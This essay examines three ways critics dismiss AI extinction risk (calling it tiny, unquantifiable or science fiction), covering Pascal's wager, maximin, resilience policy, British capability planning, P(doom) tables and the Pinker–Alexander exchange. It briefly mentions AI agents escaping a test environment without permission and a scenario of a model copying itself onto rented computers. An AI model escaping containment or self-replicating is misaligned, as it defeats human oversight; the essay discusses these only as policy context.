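Critics often compare the case for precautions with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because they would risk a finite loss for an infinite reward. In their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in people who consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent every future life. On that view, reducing the risk should always be everyone's top priority, however small it is.

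Pascal's mugging is a related thought experiment, which Yudkowsky devised and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in a 2009 paper. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

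The comparison is fair when the probability is tiny and the stakes have no limit. Suppose someone puts the probability of AI extinction at one in a trillion but says extinction would prevent 10²⁰ future lives. The expected loss is 100 million lives. If a critic persuades them to divide the probability by a thousand, they can keep the expected loss the same by assuming a thousand times as many future lives. A government that accepted such arguments would let whoever assumed the largest future population set its priorities.

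The Pascalian comparison doesn't fit an opponent who puts the risk at 10%. Hubinger's estimate implies an enormous expected loss even without counting any descendants, and people routinely take precautions against much smaller risks. Even a one-in-a-million risk is too large to be Pascalian. At the earlier value of $13 million a life, that risk implies an expected loss of $4.4 billion in the United States alone, so a programme that removed a hundredth of it would be worth up to $44 million.

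Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do on preventing catastrophes in general. They reject the argument from future generations as a basis for government policy because it implies that people today should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They write that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures, perhaps including a halt to AI development, if the estimate were sound. So their objection to Hubinger is that the 10% has no basis, and the comparison with Pascal adds nothing to it. A critic who uses the comparison has to show that the probability is tiny, which someone who says that nobody can estimate it can't do.

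Unlimited stakes can also support building AI. In Jones's growth model, if risk aversion is 1 or less and AI would make consumption infinite, people should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers assumptions that limit how good life can get.

### Choosing without a number

Someone who won't give a probability still needs a way to choose between policies. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks in *'We simply do not know'* (2024) how governments should respond if AI creates a risk of extinction whose probability nobody knows.

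One way to choose a policy without estimating the probability of extinction is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of continuing to develop AI is extinction, and the worst result of a pause is slower growth and later cures, maximin favours the pause.

But the answer depends on which outcomes people include. Suppose a pause might leave the world without the AI needed to stop a deadly pandemic, or might drive research into a secret laboratory with no safety staff. Extinction is then the worst outcome of both options, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A paper from AEI, a Washington think tank, recommends examining the worst cases of releasing an AI system and of not releasing it, but says the final decision still requires judgement.

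Sunstein understands why maximin tempts officials, but he thinks it causes serious problems when eliminating the worst case is very costly, creates uncertain risks of its own, or gives up the chance of enormous benefits. A ban on advanced AI might have all three problems. Maximin is easier to defend for a precaution such as requiring AI companies to secure their test systems, because the worst it could do is waste some money.

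A more moderate rule is to take precautions only against catastrophes that are plausible enough. An article on the legal site Lawfare defends maximin for AI on the condition that the technology creates a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm". This condition excludes disasters that are merely imaginable. But "nontrivial" sounds like a rough probability, so someone who refuses to estimate the risk can't easily tell whether AI meets the condition.

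Officials could base the test on evidence instead. For example, they could require companies to take precautions once an AI system has escaped from a test environment without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. They would then not need to estimate the probability of extinction, though someone would still have to decide which events count as warnings and how much to require after each one.

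Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would be worth having across a wide range of estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay, they call this approach resilience. The summary by Austin ML Journal Club lists four kinds of measure:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and administrative abilities that a good defence requires;
- doing things that help however AI develops;
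- adopting measures designed for a world in which AI stays under human control.

Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at 10% could both support most of these measures. Better computer security, for example, is useful against ordinary criminals as well as a superintelligence. Measures that assume people keep control are an exception, because they could be useless in the case Hubinger fears.

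In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and once a dangerous model has leaked, there may be nothing left to restrict. Resilience spreads defences across society, but it needs many more people and organisations to act, a difficulty Downes highlights in a commentary on the essay.

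In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader exposed a gap in this rule by asking whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Most resilience measures would, but they might not be enough. A smoke alarm is worth having whether or not the wiring is faulty, but a family that saw sparks coming from the walls would also turn off the electricity. The rule identifies precautions that nearly everyone can accept, but it doesn't settle whether to take the expensive ones that people argue about.

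### Whether restrictions could raise the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably raise the risk may require the kind of estimate they reject.

A critical summary of the 2025 essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes the essay's warning that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Someone could accept that warning and still favour the measures, because AI might not turn out to be normal.

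Let q be the probability that advanced AI is very hard to control. Suppose that restrictions would lower the risk of extinction by a percentage points if it is, and raise the risk by b percentage points if it isn't. Restrictions lower the risk overall if

q × a > (1 − q) × b

If a is 5 and b is 0.1, restrictions reduce the overall risk whenever q is above about 2%. To oppose them on these grounds, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to be at least 98% sure that AI is not so hard to control. If a and b are equal, they need only think this is more likely than not. These figures are invented, but they show that anyone making the argument needs at least a rough estimate of q, a, and b. Such estimates differ from a probability of extinction, but they are just as hard to justify from past cases or a tested theory.

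They could avoid the problem by showing that restrictions raise the risk whether or not AI is hard to control, because then the value of q wouldn't matter. A ban might do this by driving development into secret military projects, for instance. Their point about the single chokepoint could become part of such an argument, but on its own it shows only that restrictions may fail, not that they would increase the danger.

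### Calling it science fiction

If AI extinction is a fantasy, governments needn't spend money or attention on preventing it, but nothing else follows about AI policy. Marcus, for example, told Business Insider that he considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks, and he could consistently support strict laws against both. Someone else could call extinction a fantasy and want no AI laws.

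The Pentagon came close to this kind of dismissal in its reply to Coxon's warning. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a conference in Washington that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", The Next Web reported. He called Coxon's message a collection of existing fears in one well-written tweet. But he also said that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could mitigate the potential harms.

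Michael didn't say that the danger was impossible, very unlikely or beyond anyone's ability to estimate. If he meant that companies and officials could keep the risk small, he was making a claim about probability, and reporters could have asked what evidence would change his mind. If he meant that the scenario was a fantasy, only AI's other harms would have needed mitigating. The department was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of the company's models, and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

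A person who gives AI extinction a probability of one in a million has a reason to pay for some monitoring for evidence of the risk. Someone who considers it science fiction would probably cut that budget first, which saves money but might mean missing the kind of evidence that Marcus asks for.

### How the British government plans for unlikely disasters

British officials use one method that requires probabilities and another that doesn't. The National Security Risk Assessment ranks threats by likelihood and impact, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years.

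That floor is about 0.07% between now and 2100. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is above it, while an estimate of 0.01% over the same period would be below it. The two-year limit could exclude AI extinction even for someone who put the risk at 10% but expected the danger to come later. So officials may leave the risk out of the ranking without having judged it small.

Ranking likely threats can also give officials too much confidence in one scenario. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it didn't allow for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID was.

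The government therefore also tests what it could do in an emergency, whatever the cause. In 2026 its National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 kinds of response. Mengesha and colleagues want officials to apply the same method to AI. They imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers and ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone would have the legal power to shut the computers down. Officials can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is.

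The researchers tried the method on scenarios involving loss of control, seizures of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. They rated 13 of the 65 government abilities on their list and compared several rules for choosing between them. One rule favoured abilities that would help in many scenarios without backfiring, while another considered only the worst scenarios. The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules.

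If that result held up, a government could begin preparing before its members agreed on a probability or on how cautious to be. But the research team produced the ratings itself, with at most two for each ability, and doesn't put much weight on the ranking. The result was also very different under one rule, which counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use.

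The choice of scenarios can also influence the result, much as a probability would. When American officials drew up a similar list of abilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, the list leaned heavily towards preventing attacks. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing scenarios that differ as much as possible and weighting them equally. But giving a rogue superintelligence the same weight as a cyberattack on a power station is still a judgement about how much each one matters.

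## Why both sides treat the three as one

People who compile lists of P(doom) estimates have to decide what to enter for critics who never gave one. They often turn a critic's words into a percentage, and readers then mistake a comparison or a joke for an estimate.

### How a remark becomes a percentage

A widely copied, volunteer-edited online table had entries for 39 people in November 2026. Some had worked out their own figures. Yoshua Bengio, for example, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told an interviewer that he "got around, like, 20 per cent". The three lowest entries are harder to trace to anything the people listed said.

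The table gives LeCun's P(doom) as less than 0.01%, with the quoted note "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The note contains no percentage, and the headline of the news article the editors cite is about another researcher's prediction. LeCun may have given the figure somewhere, but it looks like somebody else converted his remark about the asteroid into a percentage.

If so, it is a poor translation. The estimate that Ord and his co-authors cite for a large asteroid impact comes to about 7 in 100 million between now and 2100, and people might survive the impact. Taken literally, LeCun's remark means a probability at least 1,400 times lower than 0.01%. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be at most 560 lives rather than 800,000. But LeCun may not have looked up the odds. People often mention asteroids to mean that something won't happen, and if he imagined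 about a 1 in 10,000 chance of one killing everyone, the table describes his belief well enough.

Others have since treated the figure as LeCun's own. The newsletter Impact AI lists it among individual researchers' predictions, and Growiec and Prettner used it in calculating how much to spend on avoiding the danger. Another reference site, Longterm Wiki, has a page on LeCun that gives his P(doom) as "~0%", with "high" confidence, and cites a 2024 interview.

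A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* caught this kind of mistake. The commenter followed a link that was supposed to show LeCun seeing "zero threat" from AI and found that his tweet neither made nor implied that claim. The commenter thought LeCun's position was more like a plan to carry on because the problem looks manageable, and to reconsider if things start to look bleak.

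The software engineer Grady Booch has an entry of about 0%. In his note, he compares the chance of AI doom to that of "all the oxygen in my room spontaneously moving to a corner" and suffocating him. Physics allows this, but "about 0%" is a fair summary of its probability. A room of 50 cubic metres contains about 2.6 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If each has a one-in-eight chance of being in a particular eighth of the room, the probability that they are all there at once has roughly 240 trillion trillion zeros after the decimal point.

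Booch's comparison has the form of a tiny-probability claim, but in practice it amounts to saying that AI extinction is impossible. Evidence 100 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't would remove only two of the zeros in that probability. Nobody could be that sure of any argument about AI, so Booch was probably exaggerating for effect.

The table lists Andreessen's estimate as 0% but quotes nothing he said to support it. Its editors cite a March 2024 *New Yorker* article about people who fear AI, and they date the estimate to 19 June 2024, the day one of them looked up the article. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen called the idea that AI will kill humanity a category error, but a person can believe that without assigning extinction a probability of zero.

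The same thing happens to people who take the danger seriously. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis both appear as ">0%", with notes that the risk is "Big enough to take seriously" and "Worth researching really carefully". That figure would also fit Yampolskiy's 99.99%, so readers learn almost nothing from these entries. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, appears as 10–90% because he wrote that he had little sympathy for people whose odds of an AI takeover fell outside that range. Yudkowsky appears as more than 95%, with no date, although he has said that he doesn't put numbers on his intuition.

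### What LeCun has said

LeCun has made all three kinds of dismissal. In 2023 he told the BBC that talk of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He called the idea of AI taking over "a projection of human nature on machines", which is close to calling it a category error. His 2024 answer to the *Wall Street Journal* could belong to any of the three kinds. Asked whether AI would become clever enough to threaten humanity, he replied that this was "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported.

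In a September 2026 reply reported by Axios, he said that any guess at P(doom) was a wild one, but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The first part sounds like a refusal to quantify, but the second is a claim about probability.

The two parts can be consistent. You can see that one stranger is taller than another without knowing the height of either. If LeCun means that nobody can tell whether the risk is 0.001% or 0.1%, he can still believe that it is well below the risk of nuclear war. But if he means that nobody knows anything about the probability, his ranking is a wild guess too. He also needs a reason for the ranking, unlike someone who only refuses to give a number.

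The ranking caps his estimate, but the cap is fairly high. If he gives a nuclear holocaust a 5% chance this century, he could still give AI doom 0.5%, about 70,000 times the figure his asteroid remark implies if taken literally.

A nuclear holocaust could also leave survivors. If one in a hundred such wars killed everyone, a 5% chance of war would mean a 0.05% chance of extinction. A 0.5% chance of AI doom would be a tenth of the chance of war, consistent with LeCun's ranking, but ten times the chance that nuclear war ends humanity. His ranking therefore doesn't imply that nuclear weapons are the greater threat to human survival.

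### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

Pinker and Alexander argued about AI extinction in public for two months in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September Alexander complained on X that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" enough times, and challenged him to a debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that formal debates reward clever put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. But he maintained that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material because its task is to make paperclips.

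This is a science-fiction claim about particular stories. The word "most" allows for scenarios that aren't preposterous, and the letter's subtitle describes the dangers of AI as real.

Pinker's letter also gave four arguments. The first was that people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. This argument could support two of the three dismissals. If it means that "superintelligence" is a confused idea, the scenario can't be assigned a probability. It could instead mean that a very clever machine would still need slow experiments before it could build a weapon, which is a reason to think the probability is low.

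Alexander replied to this argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will be more intelligent than people. None of this requires a machine that knows everything. The models that are best at translating languages also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, so it makes sense to call one model more intelligent than another overall. Alexander also listed times when Pinker had doubted that AI would get much better. In 2023, for instance, Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon.

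Alexander's reply works well against the first version of the argument. Pinker's record also gives readers less reason to trust an estimate that depends on what AI will be unable to do. But someone can accept that GPT-9 will be cleverer than any person and still think it would have to wait for its experiments, or would have no reason to kill anyone. A trend in AI's abilities also doesn't favour 25% over 2.5%, so a critic who says nobody can justify a number can accept everything in the previous paragraph.

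In the essay he published in November, Pinker objects to the size of Alexander's estimate, which puts the chance of AI killing everyone at between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarks that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, judging by the betting market he links to. The comparison persuades only readers who already think extinction is less likely than Rubio's nomination.

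The comparison is also a little unfair, because Rubio has until 2028 and Alexander's estimate has no end date. Pinker acknowledges the missing date and supplies 2027, the single most likely year according to *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander helped write. But in the passage Pinker quotes from it, the AI kills people in mid-2030, so 2027 can't be the year its authors expected everyone to die.

Another of Pinker's replies is a refusal to quantify. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a commentary in the novelist's voice, reports that he answered Alexander's estimate of 25% to 30% with the phrase "moods with decimal points". Alexander's figure is a range with no decimal point, so the complaint about false precision doesn't apply. The complaint about moods is more serious. If Pinker means that the number isn't based on evidence, he agrees with Gold and Shendruk. If he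 means that it only expresses how Alexander feels, then it can't be too high or too low, and the comparison with Rubio makes sense only as a way of asking whether Alexander believes his own number.

Alexander (2024) defends probabilities for one-off events against the claim that such numbers are meaningless, but not against the complaint that estimates of AI extinction risk have no evidence behind them.

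### Pinker's earlier objections

Pinker had made other kinds of objection before 2026. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* quotes a passage from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* in which he complained about "the drumbeat of doom". He argued that people who think humanity is finished won't make sacrifices to protect it, and cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the world's future looked grim and that they should therefore focus on themselves and their loved ones.

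The survey doesn't show that warnings made anyone selfish, since selfish people may simply be more pessimistic. Even if warnings do have this effect, that is a reason to be careful about giving them and has no bearing on how likely AI is to kill everyone.

*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (Freitas-Groff, 2018) summarises Pinker as fearing that humanity would neglect near-term problems while obsessing over very small risks. Freitas-Groff replies that this begs the question, because whether AI deserves resources depends on whether it is a serious risk. Freitas-Groff also calls the probability small, but thinks a reasonable person who knew the case for worrying would want to spend at least a modest amount on the problem. So the two writers could agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about what to do.

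By 2023 Pinker's emphasis had changed. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he described discussions of the subject as cut off from every source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination". He added that people who fear AI build long chains of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". The first remark claims that the risk is science fiction. The second could support a low estimate if each assumption has a modest probability, or a refusal to estimate if nobody can say how probable the assumptions are.

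Pinker has made all three kinds of objection over eight years. He didn't obviously retreat from one to another when Alexander challenged him, because he had called the risk small and the scenarios imaginary long before that. But anyone who wants to refute "Pinker's view" has to choose which part of it to refute.

### Why refusals sound like low estimates

Many people who fear AI think that everyone has a credence about everything, whether or not they admit it. This idea goes back to Ramsey's and de Finetti's accounts of belief as betting. On this view, anyone who refuses to give a number is withholding one. If that person also seems calm, listeners will naturally assume the number is low.

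The inference is sometimes right. LeCun called every guess wild and then ranked the danger, so he has at least a rough idea of its size. But the inference is completely wrong about Yudkowsky, and it would also be wrong about Gowers, who writes that he doesn't really know how worried he should be. In September 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and given up research to work on AI safety, announced a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers agreed to join its advisory panel. He had always worried more about climate change, but because the stakes were so high and he was so unsure, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk from AI.

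In a 2023 essay, Alexander called the opposite reaction to ignorance the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which means reasoning from "nobody knows what AI will do" to "so it will be fine". He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody could foresee the long-run effects of AI, any more than people in Gutenberg's time could foresee those of printing. Cowen concluded that extinction was a distant possibility, like every other future that anyone might imagine.

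Cowen is right that any one detailed future is very unlikely, but extinction covers many detailed futures, and their combined probability need not be small. Similarly, a lottery usually has a winner even though each ticket is almost certain to lose. To know whether extinction is a distant possibility, you would have to know how much of the total probability belongs to the futures in which everyone dies, and you can't infer that from ignorance. You can't infer that the share is at least 10% either, so people who argue "nobody knows, so we should be terrified" make the same mistake in the other direction.

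*Red-teaming existential risk from AI* comes close to the fallacy. It argues that people ought to dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores, and that focusing on existential risk distracts from the "real negative externalities" of AI today. The first claim is a refusal to quantify the risk, because dismissing a forecast leaves people without one. But the second claim depends on some idea of how large the danger is, because a danger distracts from other problems only if it gets more attention than it deserves.

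The label "safe uncertainty fallacy" doesn't fit everyone who argues for inaction because the risk is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule about who bears the burden of proof doesn't assume that AI is safe, so anyone who accuses them of the fallacy has confused their refusal to estimate the risk with a low estimate.

### Why critics combine them

A critic replying to Hubinger's 10% doesn't need to choose between the three dismissals, because all of them count against it. The description of a podcast with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), contains three questions in quick succession: whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the "precise-sounding" estimates of extinction come from. A sceptical answer to the first would support a low probability, one to the second would suggest that the scenario is confused,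 and one to the third would be a refusal to quantify the risk.

Shendruk also mixes them in an article about the lack of data behind P(doom). The article criticizes the 10% figure for lending authority to "an otherwise wild claim", but it also illustrates the danger with Skynet and HAL 9000, the murderous computers of the *Terminator* films and *2001*. Readers could easily finish it believing that the risk is negligible, although it gives evidence only that the number is unreliable. These examples show that critics combine the three, but their reasons are more conjectural.

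One possible reason is that the critics want the same policies. People who all oppose a ban on superintelligence have little to gain from correcting each other's arguments. Yet Pinker and Alexander have very different views of the risk, and Robbins notes that both think AI is dangerous and that, for now, governments should regulate it but not ban it. As Robbins describes him, Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research failed. A shared policy is therefore a poor guide to what someone believes about the probability.

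Critics may also change claims under pressure. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel calls a similar manoeuvre "motte and bailey", after a medieval castle whose occupants lived in a courtyard, the bailey, and retreated to a secure tower, the motte, when attacked. A critic might say that AI will never kill everyone, retreat to "nobody can know the probability" when asked for evidence, and return to the first claim once the questioner has gone. Defenders of high estimates could do the same by announcing 10% and calling it a wild guess when challenged.

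LeCun's and Pinker's statements are not good evidence of this manoeuvre, because most were made months or years apart and people are entitled to have several objections. Researchers could test for it better by interviewing critics, asking them for evidence, seeing whether they change claims, and returning to the subject an hour later. They could also use the comparison with bags of balls to question people who refuse to give a number. If most of them placed AI extinction below one in a million, those who suspect a hidden low estimate would have some support.

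### Holding all three in order

A critic can also honestly hold more than one of these views, as fallbacks. Newport writes that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines and don't know whether they are possible, and that "if they are possible" we are many key innovations away from building them. The "if" makes the second claim conditional, so he isn't claiming that such machines are both impossible and far off. Someone who persuades him that they are possible still has to deal with the claim that they are distant.

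Freud told a joke about a man whose neighbour accuses him of returning a borrowed kettle with a hole in it. The man replies that he gave it back undamaged, that it already had the hole when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it. Any one defence would be enough, but they can't all be true. He would have done better to say, "I never borrowed it, and if I did, I gave it back undamaged."

A critic of AI risk could similarly say, "The scenario is a fantasy. If you show me it isn't, I think it's extremely unlikely, because an AI couldn't reach everyone. If you show me it could, then I don't think anyone knows how likely it is." Each step gives up something the previous step asserted. The order matters. It is much harder to defend "nobody can estimate it, and if they could, the answer would be tiny," because a person who knows the answer would be tiny has already estimated it.

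However, a critic who falls back on "nobody knows" after losing the first two arguments can't keep the policy those arguments supported. They should at least want more people to find out, as Gowers does.

### Four questions for sorting a statement

Four questions are usually enough to tell which kind of dismissal someone has made.

| Question | Tiny-probability claim | Refusal to quantify | Science-fiction claim |
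|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker accept that AI extinction could happen? | Yes | Often | No, or not in any way worth discussing |
| Does the statement say or imply how likely it is? | Yes | No | Only if it means "impossible" |
| Would the speaker object just as much to an estimate of one in a million? | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| What would answer the objection? | Evidence against the reasons for the low figure | A number that the speaker could accept as justified | A believable account of how it would happen |

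Harford begins his column by asking whether the robots will kill us all. He answers, "Hard to say," and adds, "why not just make up a number and call it P(doom)?" He evidently accepts that it could happen but doesn't suggest how likely it is, so readers who conclude that he considers the risk tiny are adding that themselves. He would presumably object to a figure of one in a million as much as to 10%, since both would be made up. He refuses to give a number because it would be unjustified, and a reliable way of estimating the risk would answer this complaint.

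The subtitle of Marcus's September essay is a complaint about a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". This is a science-fiction claim, because the word "fantasies" suggests that the scenario isn't worth discussing and the phrase gives no probability. An estimate of one in a million might not bother Marcus much, but it wouldn't satisfy him either, since he asks for an explanation of how a machine would kill everyone.

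However, the same person can make statements that these questions classify differently. Marcus has also given a P(doom) of about 3%, and the headline above the same subtitle claims that the probability is tiny, but only for the years to 2030. A reply to the headline would have to address how quickly AI is becoming dangerous, while a reply to the subtitle would have to describe a way an AI could kill everyone.
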